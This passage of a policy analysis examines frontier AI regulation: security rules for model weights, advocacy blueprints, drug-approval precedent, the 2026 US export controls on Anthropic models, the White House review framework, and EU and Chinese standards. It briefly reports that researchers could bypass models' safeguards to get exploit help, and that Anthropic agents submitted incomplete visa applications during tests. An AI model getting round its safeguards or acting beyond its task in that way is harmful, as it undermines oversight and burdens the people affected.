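Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The table gives two hypothetical versions of a requirement to prevent this.

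| | As a principle | As detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A developer must protect its weights against theft by any attacker likely to target them. | A developer must encrypt stored weights, have two employees approve each export, and limit outgoing data from the servers that hold weights to 10 gigabytes a day. |
| What an inspector asks | Would these defences stop a capable attacker? | Did the developer take each step? |
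| Who needs the most expertise | The developer and the inspector | The official who drafts the rules |
| How it can fail | The developer underestimates the attacker, and nobody corrects it before the theft. | The developer takes every step, and the attacker finds another way in. |

The limit on outgoing data shows how a rule can become outdated while everyone obeys it. If a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, a thief staying under the limit needs 200 days to copy them. If the developer later compresses the model to 200 gigabytes, the thief needs only 20 days.

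A better rule might require that copying the weights out take at least 200 days. Inspectors could still check compliance with arithmetic, and the developer would have to lower its limit on outbound data rates whenever it compressed a model.

Schuett and colleagues place security in the middle of the range between principles and rules. Nobody is sure which attacks on AI systems are feasible or how well the defences work, but experts have already drafted fairly prescriptive guidance, and national security agencies have long experience countering foreign spies. Some of that knowledge is secret, so officials may struggle to justify a detailed security rule to the public. They could publish the required result and give developers confidential advice on how to achieve it.

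### A minimum that can only rise

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, published the blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026. The blueprint would let only the regulator set standards. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

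Each developer would file a safety framework covering five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also state which results would force it to act and when it would notify the government.

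The regulator would publish the frameworks and then set minimum standards for all of them. It would draw on the developers' published commitments and research, technical analysis by CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing unit), independent research, and the findings of government examiners. It would repeat this process on a fixed cycle, though the blueprint does not specify how long.

Suppose three developers promise to hold back any model that helps more than 10, 8 and 3 amateurs in 100, respectively, to complete a dangerous step. ARI does not want the regulator to average industry practice, which would give a limit of 7. The regulator could choose 3 if the strictest developer had shown that this was feasible, or go lower if the research justified it. In later cycles, it could not raise the limit to 8.

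Developers have mixed incentives to demonstrate stronger safeguards, because the regulator may then require those safeguards. A company could keep quiet about a safeguard to avoid the obligation, or promote one that is cheap for itself and expensive for its rivals. The regulator would need to do its own research to notice either tactic.

A minimum that never falls might also lock in measures that later turn out to be useless. To avoid this, ARI distinguishes a technical measure from the safety margin it provides. The regulator may relax the measure if doing so leaves the public no less safe.

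In the simplest cases, the regulator could drop a requirement without making anyone less safe. Suppose a standard requires a filter that lets through 2 of every 100 harmful requests. The regulator could drop that requirement if developers found a cheaper method that lets through only 1, or if researchers found that attackers had always been able to get round the filter.

A measure that does a little good at great expense is harder to remove. A filter might cost $50 million a year and reduce the share of harmful requests that succeed from 1.1% to 1.0%. The developer might prevent far more harm by spending the money on protecting its weights. But dropping the filter would slightly reduce the margin against misuse, and the blueprint does not explain whether a gain against one risk can offset a loss against another.

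The blueprint is stricter about behaviour. It would stop developers from deploying systems that do things the regulator has previously prohibited. If a ban on certain answers about viruses turned out to hinder vaccine researchers without stopping any attackers, the regulator might be unable to lift it.

The objection has some force, especially because safety margins are hard to measure. When the evidence is unclear, an official who keeps an old measure is less likely to be blamed for an accident than one who removes it. ARI would end the whole regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but that is a clumsy way to remove a single bad test. Giving each technical measure its own expiry date would be a better safeguard, because officials would regularly have to show that it still helped.

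### The precedent of drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which evidence a drug company must provide and then rules on its application. *Certified Safe* traces this power to a 1937 disaster, when the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

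Massengill tested its product but chose the wrong tests. An AI developer could do the same, for example by checking a model for offensive language but not for help with weapons. A regulator that writes the evidence requirements can prevent this kind of mistake if it knows which dangers to look for.

In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had 60 days to reject a drug, which is also the maximum length of an NSA review under Gottheimer's bill. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress amended the law in 1962 to give the FDA 180 days and require clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness. If drug regulation is a guide, 60 days may also be too short to review a frontier model.

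An AI regulator could write detailed rules about the evidence developers must provide while leaving them free to choose their safeguards. For example, it could require a study in which amateurs attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without. The rules could set the number of participants, require independent testers and make the developer report every failure.

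A rule that required a study without specifying the number of participants would leave the most important choice to the developer. If 100 people try the task with the model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 1,000 malicious people later tried, 30 might succeed. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 participants, all of whom failed.

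Another difficulty is that volunteers in a laboratory may be less skilled or less determined than real attackers. Drug trials mostly avoid this problem because their patients resemble those who will later take the drug. Developers also modify their models after release, so a test result may soon stop applying.

*Certified Safe* recommends certifying large models the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. Under its scheme, a developer would need authorisation before training a large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for that particular model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that it met each one. The regulator would check the results before allowing deployment.

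Standards written this way could cover abilities that nobody had foreseen when the general rules came out. But each developer could bargain over its own requirements, and two rivals could end up with different ones. Publishing the requirements afterwards would make unequal treatment easier to spot.

The scheme would still depend on good tests. According to the proposal, its main challenges include writing a specific and comprehensive list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them. The proposal therefore calls for agencies and companies to improve their tests before approval begins.

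### Which agency should write the standards

ARI would accept either a single authority, such as the Commerce Department, or several bodies with separate jobs. American proposals have suggested at least five candidates for the role.

| Candidate | Proposal | Main advantage | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, with CAISI | FRONTIER Act | CAISI already tests frontier models | The department also promotes American business |
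| Energy Department | Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Its laboratories know nuclear weapons and have special hiring and pay powers | Regulating software companies would be unfamiliar work |
| Homeland Security, through CISA | 2024 Senate bill, for security standards only | Expertise in cybersecurity | Other agencies would have to handle biology and loss of control |
| NSA | Gottheimer-Lawler bill | Knowledge of state-backed hackers | It works in secret and belongs to the Defense Department, which uses AI itself |
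| New agency | Altman's testimony of 2023 | Congress could design it for the job | It would have to recruit everyone while models kept improving |

No existing agency has all the expertise the job requires. The NSA is well suited to advise on protecting model weights from foreign governments, but not to run a public rulemaking. The Energy Department's laboratories could test whether models provide help with nuclear weapons, without writing the rules. It would probably be most practical for the Commerce Department to write the standards with formal help from the others. A single department would then be responsible if a standard was missing or inadequate.

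For a rough estimate of the staff needed, suppose there are six covered developers and the government examines each of them in ARI's five areas twice a year, for a total of 60 examinations. If each examination takes five people three months, the government would need 75 full-time examiners, plus the officials who write the rules. At $300,000 per examiner, including overheads, the examiners would cost $22.5 million a year, excluding computing.

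The industry could easily afford the examiners. Six developers that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test for its top tier would together spend about $20 billion a year on AI development, and the examiners would cost about 0.11% of that. But the bill's fees cover only the administration of the developers' register. The bill appropriates no money for writing rules or licensing verifiers, so the under secretary would need money from elsewhere.

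Money alone would not solve the hiring problem. Schuett and colleagues note that AI developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and pay much more than other research institutions. A regulator limited to ordinary government pay would struggle to compete, which is a good reason to extend the laboratories' pay powers to whichever agency does the work.

### Industry capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates. In frontier AI, capture could happen without bribery, because developers have most of the information. If officials rely only on the companies to learn what is feasible, they will tend to adopt the companies' view. Schuett and colleagues consider collaboration with developers vital, but warn that regulators must guard against capture and build their own expertise.

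ARI's main safeguard is to keep the final decision with the regulator and give it several sources of information. The government would permanently keep its own examiners, even if private verifiers later took over some of the work. It would rotate the teams that examine each developer and restrict moves between examiner jobs and jobs at the companies examined. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

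These safeguards have drawbacks. An examiner who has spent a year learning one company's systems takes that knowledge away when the team rotates. A strict limit on later employment could also put off the engineers the regulator most needs. A shorter ban that applied only to the companies an official had examined would hurt recruitment less.

The FRONTIER Act requires conflict-of-interest rules for private verifiers but adds none for the officials who write the standards. General federal ethics law would still apply to those officials. Since they would decide what the verifiers look for, Congress should add conflict-of-interest rules for them too.

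### Political control

A regulator that resists the industry can still give in to a president or a cabinet secretary. Politicians might weaken a standard to help a favoured company, or tighten it to punish a critic. Broad principles make this political interference easier because they leave more to an official's judgement. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that such principles can lead to bias or arbitrary decisions.

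The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring officials to propose their rules in public and to publish their reasons when they review the coverage thresholds. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary. The bill provides no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so an under secretary who refused to weaken a rule could lose the job.

ARI relies more on limits in the statute. Congress would list the five areas of risk, and the regulator could add to them but not remove any. The law would also set criteria for standards, penalties and emergency powers, with prompt court review of any emergency order. These limits would restrain a hostile administration even if it controlled the agency, but they would not force it to write good standards, since officials could still hire too few people or take too long over a review.

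A fixed levy on developers would make it harder for politicians to underfund the agency. Congress would have to set the rate by law so that companies could not bargain over it. But if elected officials have less influence over the agency, they are also less able to intervene when the industry captures it. Regular reports to Congress and outside audits would help with both risks, and ARI proposes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, review each part of the regime before the nine years are up.

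Published standards are a safeguard too, because outsiders can compare them with the agency's decisions. According to ARI's blueprint, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified.

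## Approval without published standards in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the newest models of two American companies, although Congress had passed no licensing law and officials had published no standard for the models to meet. Anthropic shut down two models on 12 June after the government imposed export controls on them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at officials' request. These are the only two clear cases in the public record, so ARI's claim that the administration regularly prevents releases is hard to check.

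### The executive order of 2 June

The White House had started to intervene before it had a procedure for doing so. In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems on its own. The company shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House objected when Anthropic planned to add 70 more, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its users and the government. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

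President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony for an earlier version. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the signed text kept a voluntary period of early government access and ruled out reading it as a licensing requirement.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get it early.

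Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. A developer that gave the government a model on 1 September might release it to partners on 1 October and still have no date for a public release.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help amateurs make a pathogen would not meet the order's definition.

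The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not rule out blocking a model, because another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had just released. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

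Export controls normally keep sensitive goods and technology away from hostile countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on products with both civilian and military uses. It can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department uses these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China.

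The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person, including users in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Export rules allow this because they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

That outcome depended on Anthropic being unable to tell who was foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says developers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality. A developer with reliable checks could keep serving Americans after receiving such a letter. Export controls would then be a poor way to stop a dangerous release in the United States, though they could still disrupt the developer by locking out its foreign researchers.

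### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a hosted model over the internet, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Under the letter, giving someone this kind of access still counted as an export.

BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that remote use is not an export if the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access. Some members of Congress therefore seem to think BIS lacks that authority now.

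The letter relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation, section 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The letter gave this risk as its reason, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*.

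Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country. There is a practical reason for such a broad restriction, since a Russian officer could open an account through someone in Canada. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service useful to spies.

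The procedure is also disputed. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, which they said the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. That may be a good answer for the military intelligence regulation, but it does not settle whether the department could also use section 4817 without the consultation.

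### The evidence for the controls

According to public reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Users could then get help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. If so, a consistent standard would have restricted those models as well. The four House members asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had judged every model by the same standard.

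At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the unit that does such evaluations. In the week that Anthropic released its public model, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* had reported on a directive curbing CAISI.

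### GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. A second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but did not exempt Fable 5.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day. It said it had shown the government what the models could do and, at officials' request, was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to give everyone access. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes both statements and cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview.

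On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials then went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

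People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art", so a developer slightly behind the leaders cannot tell whether its model is covered.

The framework excludes open models, even those as good at hacking as the closed models it covers. Yet closed models are the only ones developers can switch off after release.

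Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies outside the briefings may decline to join because they do not know what joining involves. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still private on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House does not seem to have released it since.

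Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the consequences of a bad result.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that the announcement did not specify the group's authority.

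The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. At the meeting, the members commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

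Clayton has since become stricter about accidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said that companies are responsible when their products hack websites, and that the task force was considering making developers report incidents. His example was Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

Mandatory reporting would alert officials to accidents sooner, but it would not establish what a developer's next model has to achieve before release. The force's later work has not produced a public standard for release either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the force's members met on 3 December with companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge, to set dates for internal controls and audits.

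### The argument over de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the president now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. In its view, the steps that led to this together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also describes the June actions as a "de facto" licensing scheme. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute applied the same phrase to the private framework of August. He told Semafor it looked likely to be far more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

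The Center for American Progress worries that officials could favour political allies, for example by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats. It also notes that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over designating the company a "supply chain risk". No public evidence proves that this dispute influenced the export controls, and the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted for security reasons or out of hostility to the company.

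The government argues that early access is voluntary and that the export controls were a separate security measure under an older law. Officials removed the controls after 18 days, which supports this argument. Most developers can also still release a model without asking for approval, since only a company that receives a letter needs a licence.

Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer skips the order's procedure, and that the industry now knows this. A company that refuses voluntary review therefore has to consider the risk of an export-control letter.

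OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.6 when he answered, so his answer is better evidence of pressure on later developers than on OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement to wait does not prove that the government forced it to. The company had seen what happened to Anthropic, but it may also have shared the government's concern about hacking or wanted good relations with officials.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers, but an actual licence would give them more. A developer that completes the voluntary review under the executive order gets no permission it can rely on, and the Commerce Department could still send it a letter the next day.

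### What a licence applicant would need

A company applying for a licence needs to know what standard it must meet, when it will get a decision, the reasons for that decision, and how to challenge it. The table compares the three procedures of 2026 on those points.

| | Export controls on Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known standard | None published | None published | Classified benchmark; reported definition is vague |
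| Deadline | None published; controls lasted 18 days | None published; broad launch cleared after 12 days | Up to 30 days of access, with no duty on officials to decide by then |
| Reasons | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence; technical evidence not public | No detailed reasons published | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
| Appeal | Narrow | No published order to challenge | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |

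Anthropic had few ways to contest the letter. Export regulations generally let a company appeal to the under secretary in charge of BIS, Kessler, who would have had to overrule his own superior, Lutnick. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

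Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The end of the controls may have left the court with little to decide.

Anthropic's best remedy was to negotiate, and that worked within weeks. But Anthropic is a large company whose models the government wanted to use, and a smaller developer might not get a meeting.

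### Speed and the cost of unwritten criteria

Lutnick signed the letter on 12 June, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day, faster than any rulemaking could have produced it. The federal government can therefore get a hosted model off the market almost immediately, at least when the developer cooperates. The same letter would have had far less effect on an open model that people had already downloaded.

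Officials acted only after the release, however, and unwritten criteria make that more likely. Suppose officials privately consider a model unsafe if skilled testers can bypass its safeguards in less than 40 hours. A developer's own testers need 25 hours. If the developer knew the limit, it could strengthen the safeguards before launch. If it does not, it releases the model, attackers get a few days to exploit the weakness, and then the government steps in. At $10 million of revenue a day, an 18-day shutdown costs the developer $180 million. (All the figures except the 18 days are hypothetical.)

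Approval without published standards also harms customers. The four House members pointed out that businesses and public agencies use these models to find and repair security flaws. The first letter cut off their access along with everyone else's, and two weeks passed before officials exempted some of them. A written rule could have included the exemption from the start.

Uncertainty may also make developers less candid. Officials rely on companies to report new capabilities and weaknesses, but a company that does not know which findings could trigger a shutdown has a reason to withhold what it finds.

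Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

BIS could provide some of that clarity without a new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that, once the bureau has identified the technical features that concern it, it publish a control under a temporary category already in the export regulations. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the bureau could act quickly with a published threshold, and other developers would know what to fix before they release a model.

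## Standards bodies and codes of practice in Europe, China and the United States

A government can let standards bodies write the technical standards it needs. Their committees bring together companies, academics and sometimes consumer groups. Engineers have drafted standards for boilers, plugs and ladders for more than a century, mostly through these bodies. The standards are voluntary until a law or an official gives them legal force.

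### How a private standard gains legal force

The most direct way to make a standard binding is to refer to it in a law. A statute might require developers to protect their models according to a named security standard, so that violating the standard is illegal. If the statute names the 2026 edition, the legal duty stays the same when the committee revises the standard, but if it names "the most recent version", the committee can change the duty without new legislation.

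A law can also offer a presumption of compliance, in which the legislature sets the aim and a company that follows the standard is assumed to have met it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the law. A company may use another method, but it has to show that its method works.

An agency can also adopt a standard as its own. In the United States, an industry body drafts electricity standards, which become binding when officials approve them. Chinese officials use a technical standard to decide whether a company may launch a chatbot.

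These routes have different results when a standard is bad. Suppose a security standard misses a common attack. If following the standard only gives a company a presumption of compliance, an authority can still act against the company, but it has to prove that the company's defences were inadequate. If the law requires only that companies follow the standard, a company that is vulnerable to the attack has still complied with the law.

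### One European standard, from request to citation

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure, is presumed to comply with the requirements covered by any harmonised standards it meets. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, when legislators began to write only "essential requirements" into the law and leave the details to such standards.

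The harmonised standards now in preparation are the best evidence of how long a standards body takes to turn an AI law into technical text, although they do not deal specifically with frontier models. EN 18286, on quality management, has been through the whole process. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its products.

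The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed. Both are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. They gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had created in 2021. A revised request in 2025 matched the final wording of the Act and covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

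Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards organisation. European Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not vote or draft. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers.

The committee could not copy ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management. The Commission judged it unsuitable because its aims and its definition of risk differed from those of the AI Act. ISO standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act addresses harm to other people, so a company could manage the risk to its profits well and still endanger the public.

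In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist's requirements include reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The officials found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together.

Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, which is normally followed by a formal vote of the national members. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, which gave it legal effect. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw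 the citation.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A company that sells recruitment software and follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the duty to have a quality management system, but it still has to show that the software's training data is good enough, which is a separate requirement and will have its own standard.

EN 18286 took 41 months from the first request to citation. At the growth rate in *Certified Safe*, the computing power used to train models would grow about a hundredfold in that time, so a standard for frontier models that took as long could describe tests for systems that developers no longer build.

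### Late standards and the Commission's fallback

The standards were due in April 2025, but the revised request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national members would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition.

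Skipping the vote saves time, but a committee can then publish a text even if the enquiry reveals a flaw in it. The measures also did not clear the backlog. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), one of the most important standards, was still a draft for comment in May 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in development, though some of the published ones are technical reports that set no requirements.

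The delay then led the Commission to propose in November 2025 that the rules for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were available, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, denied that this meant "backing down from the rules", TRT World reported in *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

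Legislators settled on fixed dates instead. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives them as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The first date is a delay of 16 months and the second a delay of 12. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators said compliance was harder than expected because standards and national authorities' preparations were late.

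Fixed dates are better than the Commission's original idea because, if a law starts only when its standards are ready, the companies on the drafting committee can postpone it by working slowly. There is no evidence that anyone on JTC 21 did this deliberately, but a licensing law should not give companies a reason to.

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following these specifications gives a provider the same presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard. A provider that uses other methods must justify them as at least equivalent.

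The Commission has been reluctant to use its power to write common specifications. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might publish guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Writing ten sets of specifications would be a lot of work for officials who had relied on a committee to do it. But the threat of government-written standards puts little pressure on a late committee if the government says it has no plans to write them.

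### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU relies on a code of practice for frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The code describes how to meet these requirements.

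The Commission's AI Office ran the process and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the code as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. About 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on successive drafts, and developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, two months late but after less than a year of drafting.

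The code was drafted faster than EN 18286 mainly because a small group wrote it and did not need the agreement of national standards organisations. The drafters could also draw on safety frameworks that several developers had already published.

Chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and requires a developer to take these steps:

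1. Write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Every developer must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
3. Test the model, normally with help from independent outside evaluators.
4. Compare the results with risk levels that the developer defined in advance, allowing a safety margin.
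5. Hold back the model, or add safeguards, if the risk is unacceptable.
6. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model.

The developer must also protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. It must file the first report within two days if the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if someone steals the weights.

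The code mostly standardizes a process. It specifies which dangers a developer must examine, but the developer sets the level at which a danger becomes unacceptable. Two companies could therefore set very different limits and both comply, provided they justified them. Only the AI Office can notice that one company is much more permissive than the other, because it sees both justifications, and it can challenge either.

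### Signatories and companies outside the code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

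A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the code's and explain the differences. The Commission also warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information.

If a developer that had not signed the code used only its own staff to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, it would have to explain why its staff would find the same dangers as an independent evaluator. It might show that, in its previous three models, its testers had found every dangerous ability that a government laboratory found later. It could not defend itself by saying that the code is voluntary, because the duty to evaluate the model applies whether or not the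 developer signs.

A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but signing gives less legal protection than a harmonised standard does. The Commission's FAQ says that only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, so the Commission does not start with the burden of proving a signatory wrong. The signatory does learn what officials will look for. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since August 2026.

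The code has become the main standard for frontier models in Europe partly because there is no other. JTC 21's current request covers high-risk systems, so a harmonised standard for frontier models would need a new request and, judging by past experience, would take several years.

### Registration before launch in China

China has the closest thing to a licensing regime for chatbots. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this requirement covers ordinary chatbots. Companies apply to the CAC's provincial office, which checks the application and sends it to the national office. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

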